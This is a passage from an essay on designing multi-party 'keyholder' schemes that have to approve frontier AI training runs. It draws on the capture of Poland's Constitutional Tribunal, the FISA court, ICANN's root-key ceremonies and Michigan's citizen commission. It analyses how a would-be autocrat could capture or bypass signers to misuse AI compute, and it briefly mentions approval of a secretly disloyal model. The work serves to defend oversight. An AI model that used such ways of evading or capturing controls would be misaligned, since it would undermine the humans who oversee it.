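A single, non-renewable term would remove the need to campaign for reappointment. ICC judges serve single nine-year terms, which may help explain why they have kept ruling against powerful governments. A non-renewable term would not have protected Bustani, whom member states dismissed less than a year into a term. An official's next job may also still depend on their own government.

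Assessed funding, in which a formula sets what each state owes, is better than relying on gifts, but the OPCW already had it, and a state can still refuse to pay. If a state that provided a quarter of the budget stopped paying, a reserve equal to one year's spending would cover the gap for four years. The organisation would need to keep that reserve where no single government could freeze it.

Whether requiring a supermajority for removal would address the Bustani case depends on the details of the rule. In a more recent case, the ICC's member states removed Khan in July 2026 over alleged sexual misconduct with a junior colleague, which he denies. Alacaci and Guldogan (2026), in *War crimes court votes to remove prosecutor Karim Khan*, report that 82 of the 125 states voted for removal, 13 voted against and 15 abstained. The table applies three possible rules to both votes.

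| Votes needed for removal | Bustani, 2002 | Khan, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes for and against | Removed | Removed |
| More than half of all member states | Stays | Removed |
| Two-thirds of all member states | Stays | Stays, by two votes |

Governments might have lobbied harder or voted differently under another rule, so these results are only a rough guide. They suggest that a supermajority requirement protects an official mainly if the threshold is a share of all member states, including those that abstain or are absent. The strictest rule would also have kept in office a prosecutor whom nearly two-thirds of the members believed guilty of serious misconduct. Under that rule, any 42 of 125 members could keep a corrupt keyholder in office.

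A fair hearing can reduce the need for such a high threshold. Khan's lawyers say that a panel of three judges found no misconduct, and that the assembly would not let him or his representatives speak before the vote. The executive committee of member states had reached the opposite conclusion from the panel. An independent court with the final say on the facts would make it harder for governments to use an accusation as a pretext for removal, and for a guilty official to claim that they had.

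A staff tribunal that can reinstate dismissed officials would help only if it acted quickly and its orders were binding. In a UNICEF case in *Decisions of Administrative Tribunals of the United Nations*, the tribunal cancelled a dismissal but let the Secretary-General pay compensation instead of taking the employee back. It had already taken more than a year to get an internal report on the dismissal. A compute scheme could postpone any removal until a tribunal had ruled, but a dangerous official would keep the key in the meantime.

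It would be safer to suspend the official's key until the tribunal decides, and to count the suspended key as a refusal. Removing an official who blocked a run would then not give governments the missing signature. They could still use a false accusation to obstruct other people's runs, so the signing rule would need to include enough other keyholders to approve a run without the suspended key.

None of these protections would stop sanctions. The ICC could replace its office software, but an AI body that ran its own data centres would struggle to replace American chips. A body that only signed licences would need far less equipment and could keep its signing devices and bank accounts in several countries. Its officials would still need somewhere to live and a bank willing to serve them, so the governments that created the body should arrange both before any official has to refuse a powerful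 state.

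## Courts as keyholders, and the capture of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal

The International Criminal Court kept ruling against powerful governments even after the United States sanctioned some of its judges. A national court might be just as stubborn a keyholder, but its own government can interfere with it much more easily. In the seven-holder example, the head of state got his fourth signature from a court whose judges he had appointed. Poland's government took over the country's constitutional court in roughly this way in 2015 and 2016, without closing it or renaming it.

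### What a judge would have to decide

Designers have good reasons to consider courts as keyholders. Judges usually serve fixed terms, so a leader can't simply dismiss one after an unwelcome decision. Their duty is to the law, not to whoever appointed them. They also give written reasons, which helps other keyholders notice a decision that makes little sense.

But signing a training run is unlike most of a judge's work. Courts usually hear two sides argue about something that has already happened. A judge considering a request to train a model would have to predict what a system that doesn't exist yet might do, and the hearing might be secret, with only the developer present.

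A court could more reliably answer narrower questions, such as whether the evaluators carried out every test the law requires, whether the stated purpose falls within the law, and whether another keyholder has objected and on what grounds. A judge who asked these questions could stop a president who skipped the procedure, but would probably approve a secretly disloyal model if the paperwork was in order.

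Courts can also be slow. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had about 1,100 cases waiting in November 2026, some for more than a decade, according to TVN24's *Sąd dyscyplinarny zdecydował w sprawie Bogdana Święczkowskiego* (2026). If a court holding the keys had a backlog like that, the delay would amount to a ban on using the compute, as it would with a slow regulator.

### How Poland's government took over the Tribunal

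The Tribunal decides whether Polish laws comply with the constitution. The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elects the Tribunal's 15 judges. They serve single nine-year terms, like judges at the International Criminal Court, so the formal rules seemed to protect them well.

In October 2015, shortly before losing a parliamentary election, the centrist majority in the Sejm elected five judges. It overreached, because two of the seats would become vacant only after the parliamentary election, as ČT24's *Polská ústavní krize. Jak reagovaly evropské instituce?* explains. The other three judges were lawfully elected. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the incoming Law and Justice party, nevertheless refused to swear them in. The new Sejm annulled the election of all five judges and chose five of its own, putting three of them in seats that already had lawful holders.

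The Tribunal ruled on 3 and 9 December that the election of those three was unconstitutional. Duda swore them in anyway, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025). The Tribunal's president, called the chief justice here to avoid confusion with Poland's president, kept them from hearing cases for the next year.

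The government then changed the Tribunal's procedure. A law passed in late December 2015 required at least 13 judges for most cases and a two-thirds majority for a decision. Without the three disputed judges the Tribunal had only 12, so it could not obey the law unless it admitted them. If it admitted them and exactly 13 judges sat, a decision would need nine votes, so the five judges elected by the new Sejm could block it by voting together.

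Twelve judges struck the law down in March 2016. Under the constitution, the Tribunal's rulings take effect when the government publishes them in the official journal, but the government refused to publish this one. It also refused to publish another ruling that August. It published both in 2018, when the laws they concerned were no longer in force.

The chief justice's term ended in December 2016. Duda named Julia Przyłębska, one of the new Sejm's judges, as acting head, and she admitted the three disputed judges. She also called a meeting to nominate candidates for chief justice and held it the same day. Of the 14 judges present, eight wanted a postponement because a colleague was absent, and refused to vote. The other six, including the three disputed judges, chose the candidates, and Duda appointed Przyłębska. The EU court notes that nominating candidates without the support of a majority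 of the judges was unconstitutional.

### The same court, obeying someone else

The Tribunal kept its power to strike down laws, but the government changed who sat on it, how it reached decisions and whether anyone had to obey them. Once the government controlled the appointments, it no longer needed to withhold the Tribunal's rulings from publication.

Two of the government's most effective moves used steps that had seemed clerical. The president blocked judges by refusing to hear their oaths, and the government blocked a judgment by refusing to print it. A compute scheme could have similar hidden vetoes, because someone has to enrol each new signer, deliver requests and pass signed licences to the data centre. A designer should count those people when working out who can block a run.

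In 2017, the Tribunal dismissed a complaint from Xero Flor, a turf-growing company that wanted more compensation for damage by wild animals. One of the disputed judges sat on the panel. In May 2021, the European Court of Human Rights' *Election to Constitutional Court irregular, rendering bench unlawful* (2021) announced a unanimous finding that Poland had denied the company both a fair hearing and a "tribunal established by law".

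The Tribunal used its formal powers to fight back. In July and October 2021 it rejected the EU court's authority over the independence of Polish judges. That November, at the request of the justice minister, it ruled that part of the European Convention on Human Rights was incompatible with Poland's constitution. A captured court can therefore approve what a government wants and also give it legal grounds for ignoring outside objections.

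The EU court ruled on 18 December 2025 that serious irregularities had tainted the appointments of the three judges and of Przyłębska, and that the Tribunal was not independent and impartial as EU law requires. Notes from Poland (2025) reports that a former Law and Justice prime minister called the ruling a "usurpation". Neither European court could remove a Polish judge. The first judgment came more than five years after the disputed elections and the second ten years after, which would be far too late to stop a training run.

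### Which steps a cryptographic key would stop

Suppose the Tribunal had held a compute key in 2015. The table compares what the government did with its nearest equivalent.

| Step in Poland | Equivalent in a compute scheme | Would a key stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The president refuses to swear in three judges | An official refuses to enrol new signers | No, unless they can enrol without that official |
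| The Sejm puts other judges in their seats | A government enrols its own signers | Only if other keyholders must approve new signers |
| A law changes the quorum and majority | A law changes how many judges must sign | Yes, if the chips enforce the old number and the government can't update them alone |
| The government doesn't publish judgments | A government ignores a refusal | Yes |
| A minority of judges picks the candidates for chief justice | An ally takes over the running of the court | Only if the chief justice has no special control over the key |

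A key would have helped the Tribunal most when the government left its judgments unpublished, because chips that need the court's signature won't start without it, whatever the government publishes. But after the capture, the chips would have accepted the new majority's signatures as genuine, and a judgment from a European court would not have changed the public key in the hardware.

Dividing the court's key among all its judges would make capture slower. Suppose a government controls six of 15 judges, the number who voted in December 2016. If the court signs through panels of five and three votes are enough, a chief justice who is friendly to the government and can choose the panel can always get a signature. If the panel is random, the chance that it includes at least three of the six is about 29%. If the chips require signatures from eight of the 15 judges, the six can't sign for the court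 on their own.

Choosing panels at random is still risky if the government can withdraw a request and resubmit it. Over three independent draws, the government would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one friendly panel. The court would need to treat a resubmitted request as the same case and send it back to the same judges.

### A secret court that rarely says no

Poland's government captured the Tribunal in public, but a court that approved AI runs might have to work in secret. The closest American example is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978 to decide whether the government may conduct surveillance and searches for foreign intelligence. One person, the chief justice of the United States, chooses all 11 judges from the federal courts for terms of up to seven years.

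Usually one judge hears only from the government, because telling the targets would defeat the purpose. Since 2015 the law has provided for outside advisers in cases that raise new or significant legal questions. Most cases have no adviser, and in those no one taking part has a reason to appeal an approval.

The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) gave Congress the figures for 2025, using the federal courts' count of proposed applications:

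| Outcome | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | 157 | 61% |
| Modified | 82 | 32% |
| Denied in part | 15 | 6% |
| Denied in full | 3 | 1% |

Critics have long argued that such a low refusal rate shows that the agencies the court oversees in effect control it. Defenders reply that the government corrects or withdraws weak applications before the court formally refuses them. The government must normally submit a draft at least seven days in advance, and the court can raise questions about it. The courts' count includes changes made at this stage and applications the government withdrew after learning that the court would not grant them as submitted.

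The court's rate of modifications and denials depends heavily on whether one counts from the final applications or from the drafts. In 2025, the government filed 254 final applications, 250 of which asked for electronic surveillance. The court approved surveillance in all 250 and modified only eight orders. Counting from the drafts, it modified or at least partly denied 100 of 257, or 39%.

This is decent evidence that the judges read the applications rather than simply stamping them. It is weaker evidence that their changes mattered, since correcting a minor detail and sparing an innocent person from surveillance can each count as one modification. The judges also depend on what the government tells them. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign.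 The court had approved all four. Like Bybit's signers, its judges had relied on a misleading account, which can happen whether or not a court has been captured through appointments.

A court's refusal rate can't show whether the court is captured or is careful and receives well-prepared requests. Designers could learn more by mixing deliberately flawed requests with real ones and counting how many the judges catch. This test would reveal carelessness better than disloyalty, because a captured judge might refuse every fake and still sign the one request that mattered to a patron. An advocate assigned to argue against each run, with access to the evaluators' evidence and a right of appeal, would give an honest judge a second account of the facts.

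### Poland's attempt at repair in 2026

Law and Justice lost power in 2023, but its judges stayed on the Tribunal. Infostart's *Alkotmányos káosz fenyeget Lengyelországban* (2026) reports that in April 2026 all nine sitting judges had been chosen while the party governed. The new Sejm had elected six more in March, but President Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice supports, swore in only two. That brought the Tribunal to 11 judges, exactly the number it needs for a full bench, so it could decide major cases with the earlier majority's judges in firm control.

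All six took the oath in parliament on 9 April. The chief justice, Bogdan Święczkowski, admitted the two whom Nawrocki had sworn in and turned the other four away. In May the European Court of Human Rights ordered Poland to stop obstructing the four while it considered their case. In October the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said the president's role in the oath was ceremonial. TVN24's *Komisja Wenecka* reports the commission's advice that judges could take the oath without him if he refused, provided they kept to the prescribed form, had someone verify the oath and sent it to him.

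On 30 October a group of the new judges entered the Tribunal's building. According to Jaraczewski's *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice* (2026), Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, one of the four, invoked a rule that makes the judge with the longest judicial experience acting head when the leadership cannot act. She suspended Święczkowski and his deputy for 30 days. The Tribunal's website announced the suspensions, while its X account called them a coup and said that someone had unlawfully taken over the website (Mondo, *Totalni haos u zemlji EU, u toku je državni udar*, 2026). Nawrocki cut short a trip to Senegal and went into the Tribunal's building overnight.

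A disciplinary panel of three judges extended Święczkowski's suspension to 12 months on 26 November. It cited his exclusion of elected judges and his failure to get the Tribunal's budget adopted. But RMF24's *Jest decyzja ws. Święczkowskiego. Sąd dyscyplinarny TK poinformował* shows that two of the three were judges he had excluded. Another excluded judge, Maciej Berek, rejected the defence's request to replace the panel. Święczkowski says the decision has no legal force.

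The goal of this repair has better support than the method. The Sejm had elected the new judges, and European institutions had repeatedly told Poland to let them work. iDNES.cz's *Bývalí předsedové polského ústavního soudu podpořili změny ve vedení. Naopak kritizovali Nawrockého* (2026) reports that former heads of the Tribunal also backed the change of leadership, but that the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Warsaw called its legal basis doubtful.

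In *What the Oath-Taking Opinion Really Means*, the legal scholar Sadurski (2026) defends some departure from inherited rules. He argues that if a government writes laws to keep its power after losing an election, strict obedience to those laws can preserve the situation that voters rejected. The argument is serious because Święczkowski could otherwise have used his office to keep out the judges who might replace him. But a future government could use the same argument against honest judges. It could elect its allies as judges, have them sworn in without the president and let the most experienced of them suspend the chief justice.

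The Sejm's election of Berek to the Tribunal in September makes this worry harder to dismiss. *Prime minister's "right-hand man" elected as Polish constitutional court judge* (Notes from Poland, 2026) describes him as the prime minister's closest aide. He may prove an independent judge, but the government could have made a better choice if it wanted to show that it was ending political control of the Tribunal.

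### Replacing a captured court's key

If the Tribunal's compute key had been in a safe in its building on 30 October, whichever side opened the safe could have signed with it. The chips could have verified the signature but could not have determined who was the lawful chief justice. Repairing a captured keyholder therefore requires rules that everyone has accepted before a dispute begins.

The grounds for removal should be narrow. In December 2024 the Venice Commission warned Poland that dismissing every sitting judge would break European standards, but accepted that it could remove judges appointed to seats that were already filled. A new government can't easily stretch that test to cover judges whose decisions it dislikes, but it also doesn't cover validly appointed judges who take orders from a politician. Removing them would require proof of misconduct, and neither their accusers nor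 their possible successors should judge it.

Removal and replacement should also be separate decisions. In the seven-holder scheme, replacing the court's key could require five of the other six holders, which would have to include the allied state or the international body. A head of state who controlled the developer, the data-centre owner and the executive would have three votes, or four if he also captured the citizen panel. An honest new government would need five too, so it would have to persuade a foreign or international holder that the court had been captured. Until the holders agreed, they could suspend the court's key and count it as a refusal, as with a disputed international official. The drawback is that any two of the six could keep a captured court in place.

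The government that asked for the repair should not choose all the new judges. Ordinary turnover is a danger even when every appointment is lawful. The Tribunal has 15 judges who each serve nine years, so an average of five seats fall vacant every three years. At that rate a government can choose a majority in about five years, and Law and Justice governed for eight.

Requiring a two-thirds vote in parliament to appoint judges, as Germany does for its constitutional court, would usually give the opposition a say. But the opposition could then block appointments and leave seats empty. If five of the 15 seats were vacant and the chips still required eight signatures, eight of the remaining ten judges would have to sign. Letting the sitting judges fill long-vacant seats would end the deadlock, but also let a captured court choose its own successors. Having a separate body choose from candidates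 nominated by both sides would be safer, as long as the government did not appoint that body too.

Replacing the key would not undo what the court had already approved. The new judges would need the records of past approvals, and the other keyholders would need to re-examine any finished models before licensing further use.

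## The volunteers who help unlock the internet's root key

If Poland's Tribunal had kept a compute key in its safe, whoever took over the building could have used it. A designer can make that harder by spreading the means of opening the safe among people in many countries who hold no political office. The internet has relied on a similar arrangement since 2010. Twenty-one volunteers help the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), an American nonprofit, guard the key at the top of the internet's address system.

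### What the root key signs

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a web address into the number of the computer that hosts the site. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that DNS began with little protection against forged answers, which can send people to fake websites or redirect their email. A later addition called DNSSEC lets resolvers, the computers that look up addresses, check each answer against a chain of signatures. ICANN uses the root key to sign the working keys of Verisign, an American company. Verisign uses those keys to sign the root zone, the list at the top of DNS that covers endings such as .com and .pl. No higher key signs the root key, so each resolver needs its own trusted copy of the public root key. A thief with the private key could forge the whole chain, and resolvers that check signatures would accept the false answers if the thief could deliver them.

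### How a ceremony works

PTI, the ICANN subsidiary that operates the key, keeps it in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Staff and volunteers usually meet four times a year, alternating between the two sites. The private key stays inside signing devices that never connect to a network and can erase the key if someone tampers with them, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the volunteers.

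PTI publishes its rules under the name of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) describes these steps:

1. Two members of staff open two safes. Each knows the combination to only one. The first safe contains the signing devices, and the second contains a deposit box for each of the site's seven volunteer officers.
2. At least three officers open their boxes. Each box needs the officer's own key and a second key that the ceremony administrator, a member of staff, looks after. Inside is a smart card in a tamper-evident bag.
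3. The administrator activates a signing device with three of the cards.
4. The administrator loads a file containing the keys that Verisign wants signed, and the participants check that the file is genuine.
5. The device signs the keys. Staff then switch it off, seal the equipment and cards in bags, and lock everything away.

Participants can check the file by having a Verisign representative they know read out its digital fingerprint, in person or over a speakerphone. Software can instead check that the request follows on from the previous one. Bybit's signers had no second channel like this, so a false display was enough to deceive them.

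Every smart card has the same PIN, 11223344, which PTI publishes in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). The protection comes from the safes, the sealed bags and the number of people watching. A staff witness records every departure from the script, and an outside auditor attends, according to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*. Journalists and other members of the public can also attend. PTI broadcasts the ceremonies live, and after the one at El Segundo in February 2026 it published the annotated script, footage from three cameras and the signing logs (IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60*).

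A normal ceremony takes three or four hours and produces nine sets of signatures, enough for Verisign to run the root zone for the next quarter. Each set is valid for 21 days but is used for about ten, so a short delay in switching to the next set does no harm.

### Two signing rules

Each site has its own seven officers, and activating a device takes three of them. The second site protects the key against fire or earthquake, but it also gives a plotter another group to try. If a plotter had an independent 10% chance of capturing each officer, the chance of getting three would be about 2.6% at a particular site and about 5.1% at either site. The second site also makes obstruction harder, because preventing ordinary ceremonies at both sites would take ten refusals, five from each group.

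Three captured officers could not use the key alone, though. Staff open the safes, carry the second key to each box and operate the devices. The arrangement is therefore close to a grouped rule, in which the operator and three volunteers must all take part.

Seven other volunteers protect the backup. Each has a smart card holding a share of the key that decrypts it, and any five shares are enough. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* suggests that they keep their cards in a bank deposit box. Once a year, they typically prove they still have the card by sending a photograph of it with a secret phrase that PTI provides.

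The higher threshold makes sense because these cards are scattered around the world, where PTI can't watch them. But losing three cards would make recovery impossible, so PTI starts planning to issue a new set if more than one goes missing. Five recovery holders still could not rebuild the root key on their own, because the encrypted backups are in PTI's safes.

### Who the volunteers are

Volunteers apply by sending PTI a statement of interest. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* asks for people with integrity and sound judgement who understand DNS, and for a group that is diverse in geography, culture and experience. Nobody from ICANN, PTI or Verisign can serve. The volunteers receive no salary, though they can ask for travel costs and a stipend. PTI publishes the names of those it selects but keeps its discussions of candidates confidential.

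IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 people from 17 countries serving in November 2026. Three are American, two are Swedish, two are Czech, and the other 14 each come from a different country, including China, Zimbabwe, Brazil and Sri Lanka. The table shows when they started.

| Group | Since 2010 | Started 2011–2021 | Started 2022 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers at Culpeper | 0 | 0 | 7 |
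| Officers at El Segundo | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Recovery holders | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 14 |

The volunteers do well on some parts of an independence audit. They live under many governments, and PTI can't threaten their livelihoods because they work without pay. But the same organization appoints them all, and nearly all belong to the same profession. The people best qualified to spot a mistake in a DNS ceremony have often worked with ICANN's staff for years. The criteria also don't mention former employees or which jobs volunteers may take after they serve.

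### Replacing the people without changing the key

Replacing an officer is simple. The old and new officers go to the site, open the deposit box with the administrator and check its contents. Staff then change the lock and give the new officer two keys. A recovery holder hands their successor a card in a sealed bag, wherever suits them both. The public root key stays the same, so resolvers need no update.

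A compute scheme could copy this, even with chips like Petrie's, whose public keys nobody can change. If the private key stayed in a guarded device that several people unlocked together, whoever ran the device could replace any of them without changing the chips. But the operator could also do so without anyone else's agreement, so the scheme would need outside approval for replacements.

The root key's volunteers were rarely replaced for more than a decade. Sixteen of the original 21 served for over ten years, and at the start of 2022, ten of the 14 officers had served from the beginning. PTI then replaced 11 officers in less than four years, including all seven at Culpeper. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the most recent handovers, which involved two officers at El Segundo in February 2025 and one at Culpeper that November.

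Officers can be required to retire after five years. PTI decides the exact timing, but it can retire only one officer for length of service at each ceremony, starting with whoever has served longest. Voluntary departures take priority, and more than one officer can leave voluntarily. Recovery holders have no term limit, and three of the seven have served since 2010. The case for keeping them so long is weaker because they rarely have to do anything and so have less opportunity to gain experience.

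Experience clearly helps the officers. Someone who has attended ten ceremonies is more likely than a newcomer to notice an unfamiliar bag or a missing step. An officer told LACNIC (2025), the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, that the April 2025 ceremony was the first in two years with no exceptions to the script. Small departures from the script are evidently normal, and a new officer may find it hard to tell which ones matter.

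Officers who serve for a long time may come to trust the staff too much to object. Long service also gives a plotter more time to build a friendship, as Drift's attackers did over six months. But every replacement gives PTI another chance to choose someone agreeable. The cap of one compulsory retirement per ceremony slows this, as staggered terms do, but offers limited protection because three officers are enough to activate a device. Three of the officers at El Segundo have served for more than five years, and PTI could replace all three within its normal rules, with about a year between the first handover and the last.

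Nothing suggests that PTI has tried this, and it would matter less for DNS than for AI. A compute scheme could reduce the risk by having one body nominate replacements and another confirm them. It could also retire people on fixed dates, so that nobody could keep a friend on longer or remove a critic early.

PTI keeps 12 reserves, whom it can appoint as soon as someone leaves. Seven of them joined in 2025. A reserve list prevents long vacancies like those that could freeze a court's key. But five of the reserves are American and three are Dutch, so replacements that matched the make-up of the list would make the group less international. PTI can choose from the list with diversity in mind, which is a good use of its discretion, but the same discretion leaves it free to favour people it likes. Drawing names by lot within each region would preserve much of the diversity and remove most of that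 freedom.

### A failed lock and a pandemic

In February 2020, a failed lock on one of the safes delayed a ceremony, by two days according to the volunteer who wrote for APNIC. The ceremony took place on 16 February, and Verisign didn't need the new signatures until 1 April, so the delay did little harm.

A compute lock might leave much less time to absorb delays. If chips needed a new licence every three days, a two-day delay could stop a cluster that had nothing wrong with it. PTI avoids this problem with the root key by signing well before the deadline and letting the signatures overlap. Keyholders for compute could do the same, but each extra day of licensing in advance would be another day when they couldn't stop a run they had already licensed.

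The pandemic was a harder test, because the volunteers could not travel. On 7 April 2020, PTI changed its policy so that a ceremony could produce signatures further ahead than usual. Sixteen days later, one ceremony produced signatures for nine months instead of three. The next, in February 2021, also covered nine months. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reports that remote attendance replaced in-person ceremonies and that normal ones resumed only in 2022.

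Officers watching from home couldn't turn a key in Virginia or California, so staff must have opened the boxes for them, either with keys the officers had handed over or by force. The officers could still watch and object, but they had given up the power to stop a ceremony by withholding their keys.

This was a reasonable way to keep DNS working, but the officers lost much of their control while each ceremony authorised three times as much. Under the current policy, PTI and Verisign must agree to such an exception and their executives must approve it, but the volunteers have no vote. A head of state who wanted to get around a compute lock could likewise use an emergency to argue for longer licences and remote approval. Designers could guard against this by shortening licences in an emergency, or by letting existing runs continue while blocking new ones.

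### Changing the key itself

ICANN also has to change the root key occasionally, which is much harder than changing a volunteer because resolvers worldwide need the new public key. Most can update automatically. ICANN publishes the new key with a signature from the old one, and a resolver trusts it only after seeing it published for at least 30 days. A thief who stole the old key would have to keep control for over a month to make resolvers accept a false replacement.

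Chips could impose a similar delay, which Drift's council lacked. A new set of keyholders could not approve runs until a month after the old set had signed the change, giving the existing keyholders, courts and journalists time to object. The scheme would still need a quicker way to suspend a stolen key.

ICANN planned the first change of the root key for 11 October 2017 but postponed it when resolvers sent confusing signals about which keys they trusted. According to ICANN (2018), its board approved a new date in September 2018, and the change went ahead on 11 October that year. ICANN reported minimal disruption. A compute keyholder might face a similar decision about whether to wait, with incomplete evidence and possible harm either way. In this case, ICANN's staff and board made the decision, and the officers helped carry it out.

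ICANN intended to change the key every three years, but the second change took eight. The pandemic caused part of the delay. PTI generated a new key in April 2023 and then abandoned it because the manufacturer was about to end support for the devices that stored it. PTI switched to another manufacturer and generated the present key a year later. The signing devices in a compute scheme would also age, and their manufacturers could stop supporting them.

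The new key began signing on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN said it had completed the change as planned and was looking into reports that some systems had been affected (JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026)). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found only isolated complaints. One administrator wrote that older Ubuntu servers could no longer look up signed addresses and that emails had got stuck. The owner of an Asus router said its software included only the old key.

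PTI had prepared for more serious problems. At the February ceremony, it signed one set of keys for continuing the change and others for backing out. PTI can still return to the old key until 11 January 2027, when it plans to revoke that key, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

A router's owner has every reason to replace an outdated key, because it inconveniences them. But a data-centre owner might deliberately leave some chips on the old list of keyholders in order to get licences from a keyholder whom everyone else had dismissed. Aarne and Petrie's expiring updates would limit how long this worked.

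### What the operator could do without the volunteers

PTI's staff have physical access to everything needed to activate a device. Under their procedure, they force open a deposit box if the officer's key is unavailable, and the policy requires a plan for when too few volunteers can attend a ceremony. Once staff had three cards, they could activate a device with the published PIN. A designer applying the blocking test would therefore have to assume that, if all of PTI were captured, it could sign without the volunteers.

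Doing so secretly would be much harder. The plotters would need an administrator, a witness and someone with the combination to each safe, and they would have to deal with the cameras and access logs. At the next ceremony, the officers would probably find that their keys no longer worked or that the numbers on the bags didn't match the records. The volunteers make misuse hard to hide, although they can't physically prevent it.

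Preventing misuse of the DNS root key is best, but discovering it afterwards is still useful. ICANN could publish a new key and resolver operators could install it, although this would be disruptive. If a president used a frontier cluster to take control of the army, discovering it a month later might not help at all.

Both sites are also in the United States. The volunteer who wrote for APNIC worries that the American government could restrict access and keep foreign officers away. He or she raises the idea of another site near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore. Thirteen of the 14 officers are from other countries, including all seven at El Segundo. If the government refused them entry, neither site would have the three officers an ordinary ceremony needs. The government could also order PTI's staff to force the boxes open. Having volunteers from 17 countries therefore gives little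 protection against the government that controls both buildings.

### Could volunteers judge an AI run?

In *29th DNSSEC Root Signing Ceremony* (2017), Olaf Kolkman, an officer at Culpeper until 2022, called the ceremonies "remarkably uneventful", which is what their designers wanted. The officers know in advance what should happen, so they can recognise almost anything else as a problem, and they don't have to decide whether the result is good for the world.

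The volunteers don't decide what goes into the root zone. The root key signs only a short list of keys, and Verisign signs the zone's contents between ceremonies. If officials ordered Verisign to remove a country's domain ending from the root zone, the volunteers would not have to approve the change.

A keyholder for frontier compute would have to make that kind of contested decision. Two honest experts could disagree about whether the same test results showed that a model was safe, or whether a military project was for defence or preparation for a coup. Following a script can't settle such disagreements, and a live broadcast might reveal a company's secrets. Volunteers who knew DNS well would have no special claim to make these decisions, and a panel of ordinary citizens might have a better one.

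AI keyholders could also threaten to refuse more credibly than root-key officers can. If the root-key officers stopped attending and PTI did not work around them, the signatures would eventually expire. Resolvers that check signatures would then reject answers, and their users would be unable to reach most websites. An officer who objected to something would probably not want to cause that, so the officers' power to refuse is almost unusable. Refusing one training run would do far less harm to the public, so the threat is more credible and a plotter has more reason to get rid of whoever might make it.

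Bribing three root-key officers would not give anyone control of a country, and the briber would still need help from several of PTI's staff. AI compute keyholders who could approve a run that decided who governed a country would be worth almost any bribe, and they might face threats to their families. PTI's volunteers have no contract obliging them to carry out their duties. Asking unpaid people with other jobs to withstand such pressure would be unfair and probably unwise.

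The officers might not have the time either. If each run needed a new licence every week, they would hold 52 ceremonies a year for a single run. With three officers at each, 14 officers would have to attend about 11 ceremonies apiece, compared with one or two now. Signing a quarter's licences at once would solve that problem, but the officers would then have to wait three months for a chance to stop the run.

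Volunteers like these would be more useful for guarding the compute scheme's own rules. Changes to the keyholder set or the signing rule should be rare, and whether the proper keyholders have approved a change is mostly a matter of fact. The chips could accept such a change only with a signature from a guarded device that the volunteers help to unlock. The volunteers would compare the update's fingerprint on the signing computer with the one that each keyholder had published separately, and refuse if the two differed. This would probably have stopped a trick like the one at Bybit. It would not stop keyholders who knowingly agreed to give one person control, because their update would pass the check.

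## Randomly chosen citizens with binding power, as in Michigan

Unlike the root key's volunteers, a keyholder for compute would have to judge whether a run is acceptable. Ordinary citizens have a good claim to make that judgement, since they would have to live under anyone who used the run to seize power. A scheme could choose them by lot, a method called sortition. Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices this way, and many countries still pick jurors at random.

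Random selection is appealing here because it largely removes the power to appoint members. No leader can put a friend on the panel, and the designers can have new members drawn as often as they like. In the seven-holder example, letting the citizen panel supply the required signature was risky because the head of state might influence who sat on it. A fair draw would make influencing the membership much harder, although he might still influence what the members hear.

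Most citizens' assemblies only give advice, which governments can ignore. In Michigan, 13 citizens chosen by lot draw the boundaries of the state's electoral districts. This gives them real power over who governs, because a party that draws the boundaries can sometimes keep a majority of seats with a minority of votes.

### How Michigan chooses its commissioners

Michigan's legislature used to draw the districts itself. In November 2018, 61% of voters approved a constitutional amendment that gave the job to a new commission. The Michigan Constitution's *Independent citizens redistricting commission for state legislative and congressional districts* sets out the selection process:

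1. The secretary of state invites voters to apply, and mails applications to at least 10,000 voters chosen at random. Applicants declare under oath whether they support one of the two main parties or neither.
2. The secretary removes anyone who has recently been a candidate, party official, lobbyist or political employee, along with their close relatives.
3. A random draw picks 60 Democrats, 60 Republicans and 80 unaffiliated applicants, weighted to resemble the state's population. Half of each pool normally comes from people who answered the mailing.
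4. The four party leaders in the legislature can each strike out five names.
5. A second draw picks four Democrats, four Republicans and five unaffiliated members.

Reserving half of each pool for people who answered the mailing makes it harder to flood the lottery. If members of one movement made up half of the Republicans who applied without being asked, they would fill about a quarter of the Republican pool and win one of the four Republican seats on average.

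The lottery can draw only from people who apply. The *MICRC Evaluation Report* (2024), by the Voters Not Politicians Education Fund and the MGGG Redistricting Lab, counts 9,367 complete applications for the first commission. About 61% came from people aged 55 or over, who make up roughly 42% of the state's adults, and only 13% came from Republicans. Weighting and separate party pools correct for some of this imbalance, but they can't add the views of people who never apply.

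Ten of the 13 commissioners must vote to remove a member, and only for serious misconduct, neglect or inability to serve, after the member has had a chance to respond. The secretary of state then draws a replacement from the same pool. Commissioners earn at least a quarter of the governor's salary, and employers may not punish them for serving. The legislature can't amend the commission's maps. A court can reject a map but must send it back to the commission to redraw.

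### Two votes from each group

To adopt a map, the commission needs seven votes, including at least two Democrats, two Republicans and two unaffiliated members. This is a grouped rule in regular use. Of the 1,716 possible sets of seven commissioners, 840 satisfy it. Four Democrats and three unaffiliated members have a majority but can't pass a map.

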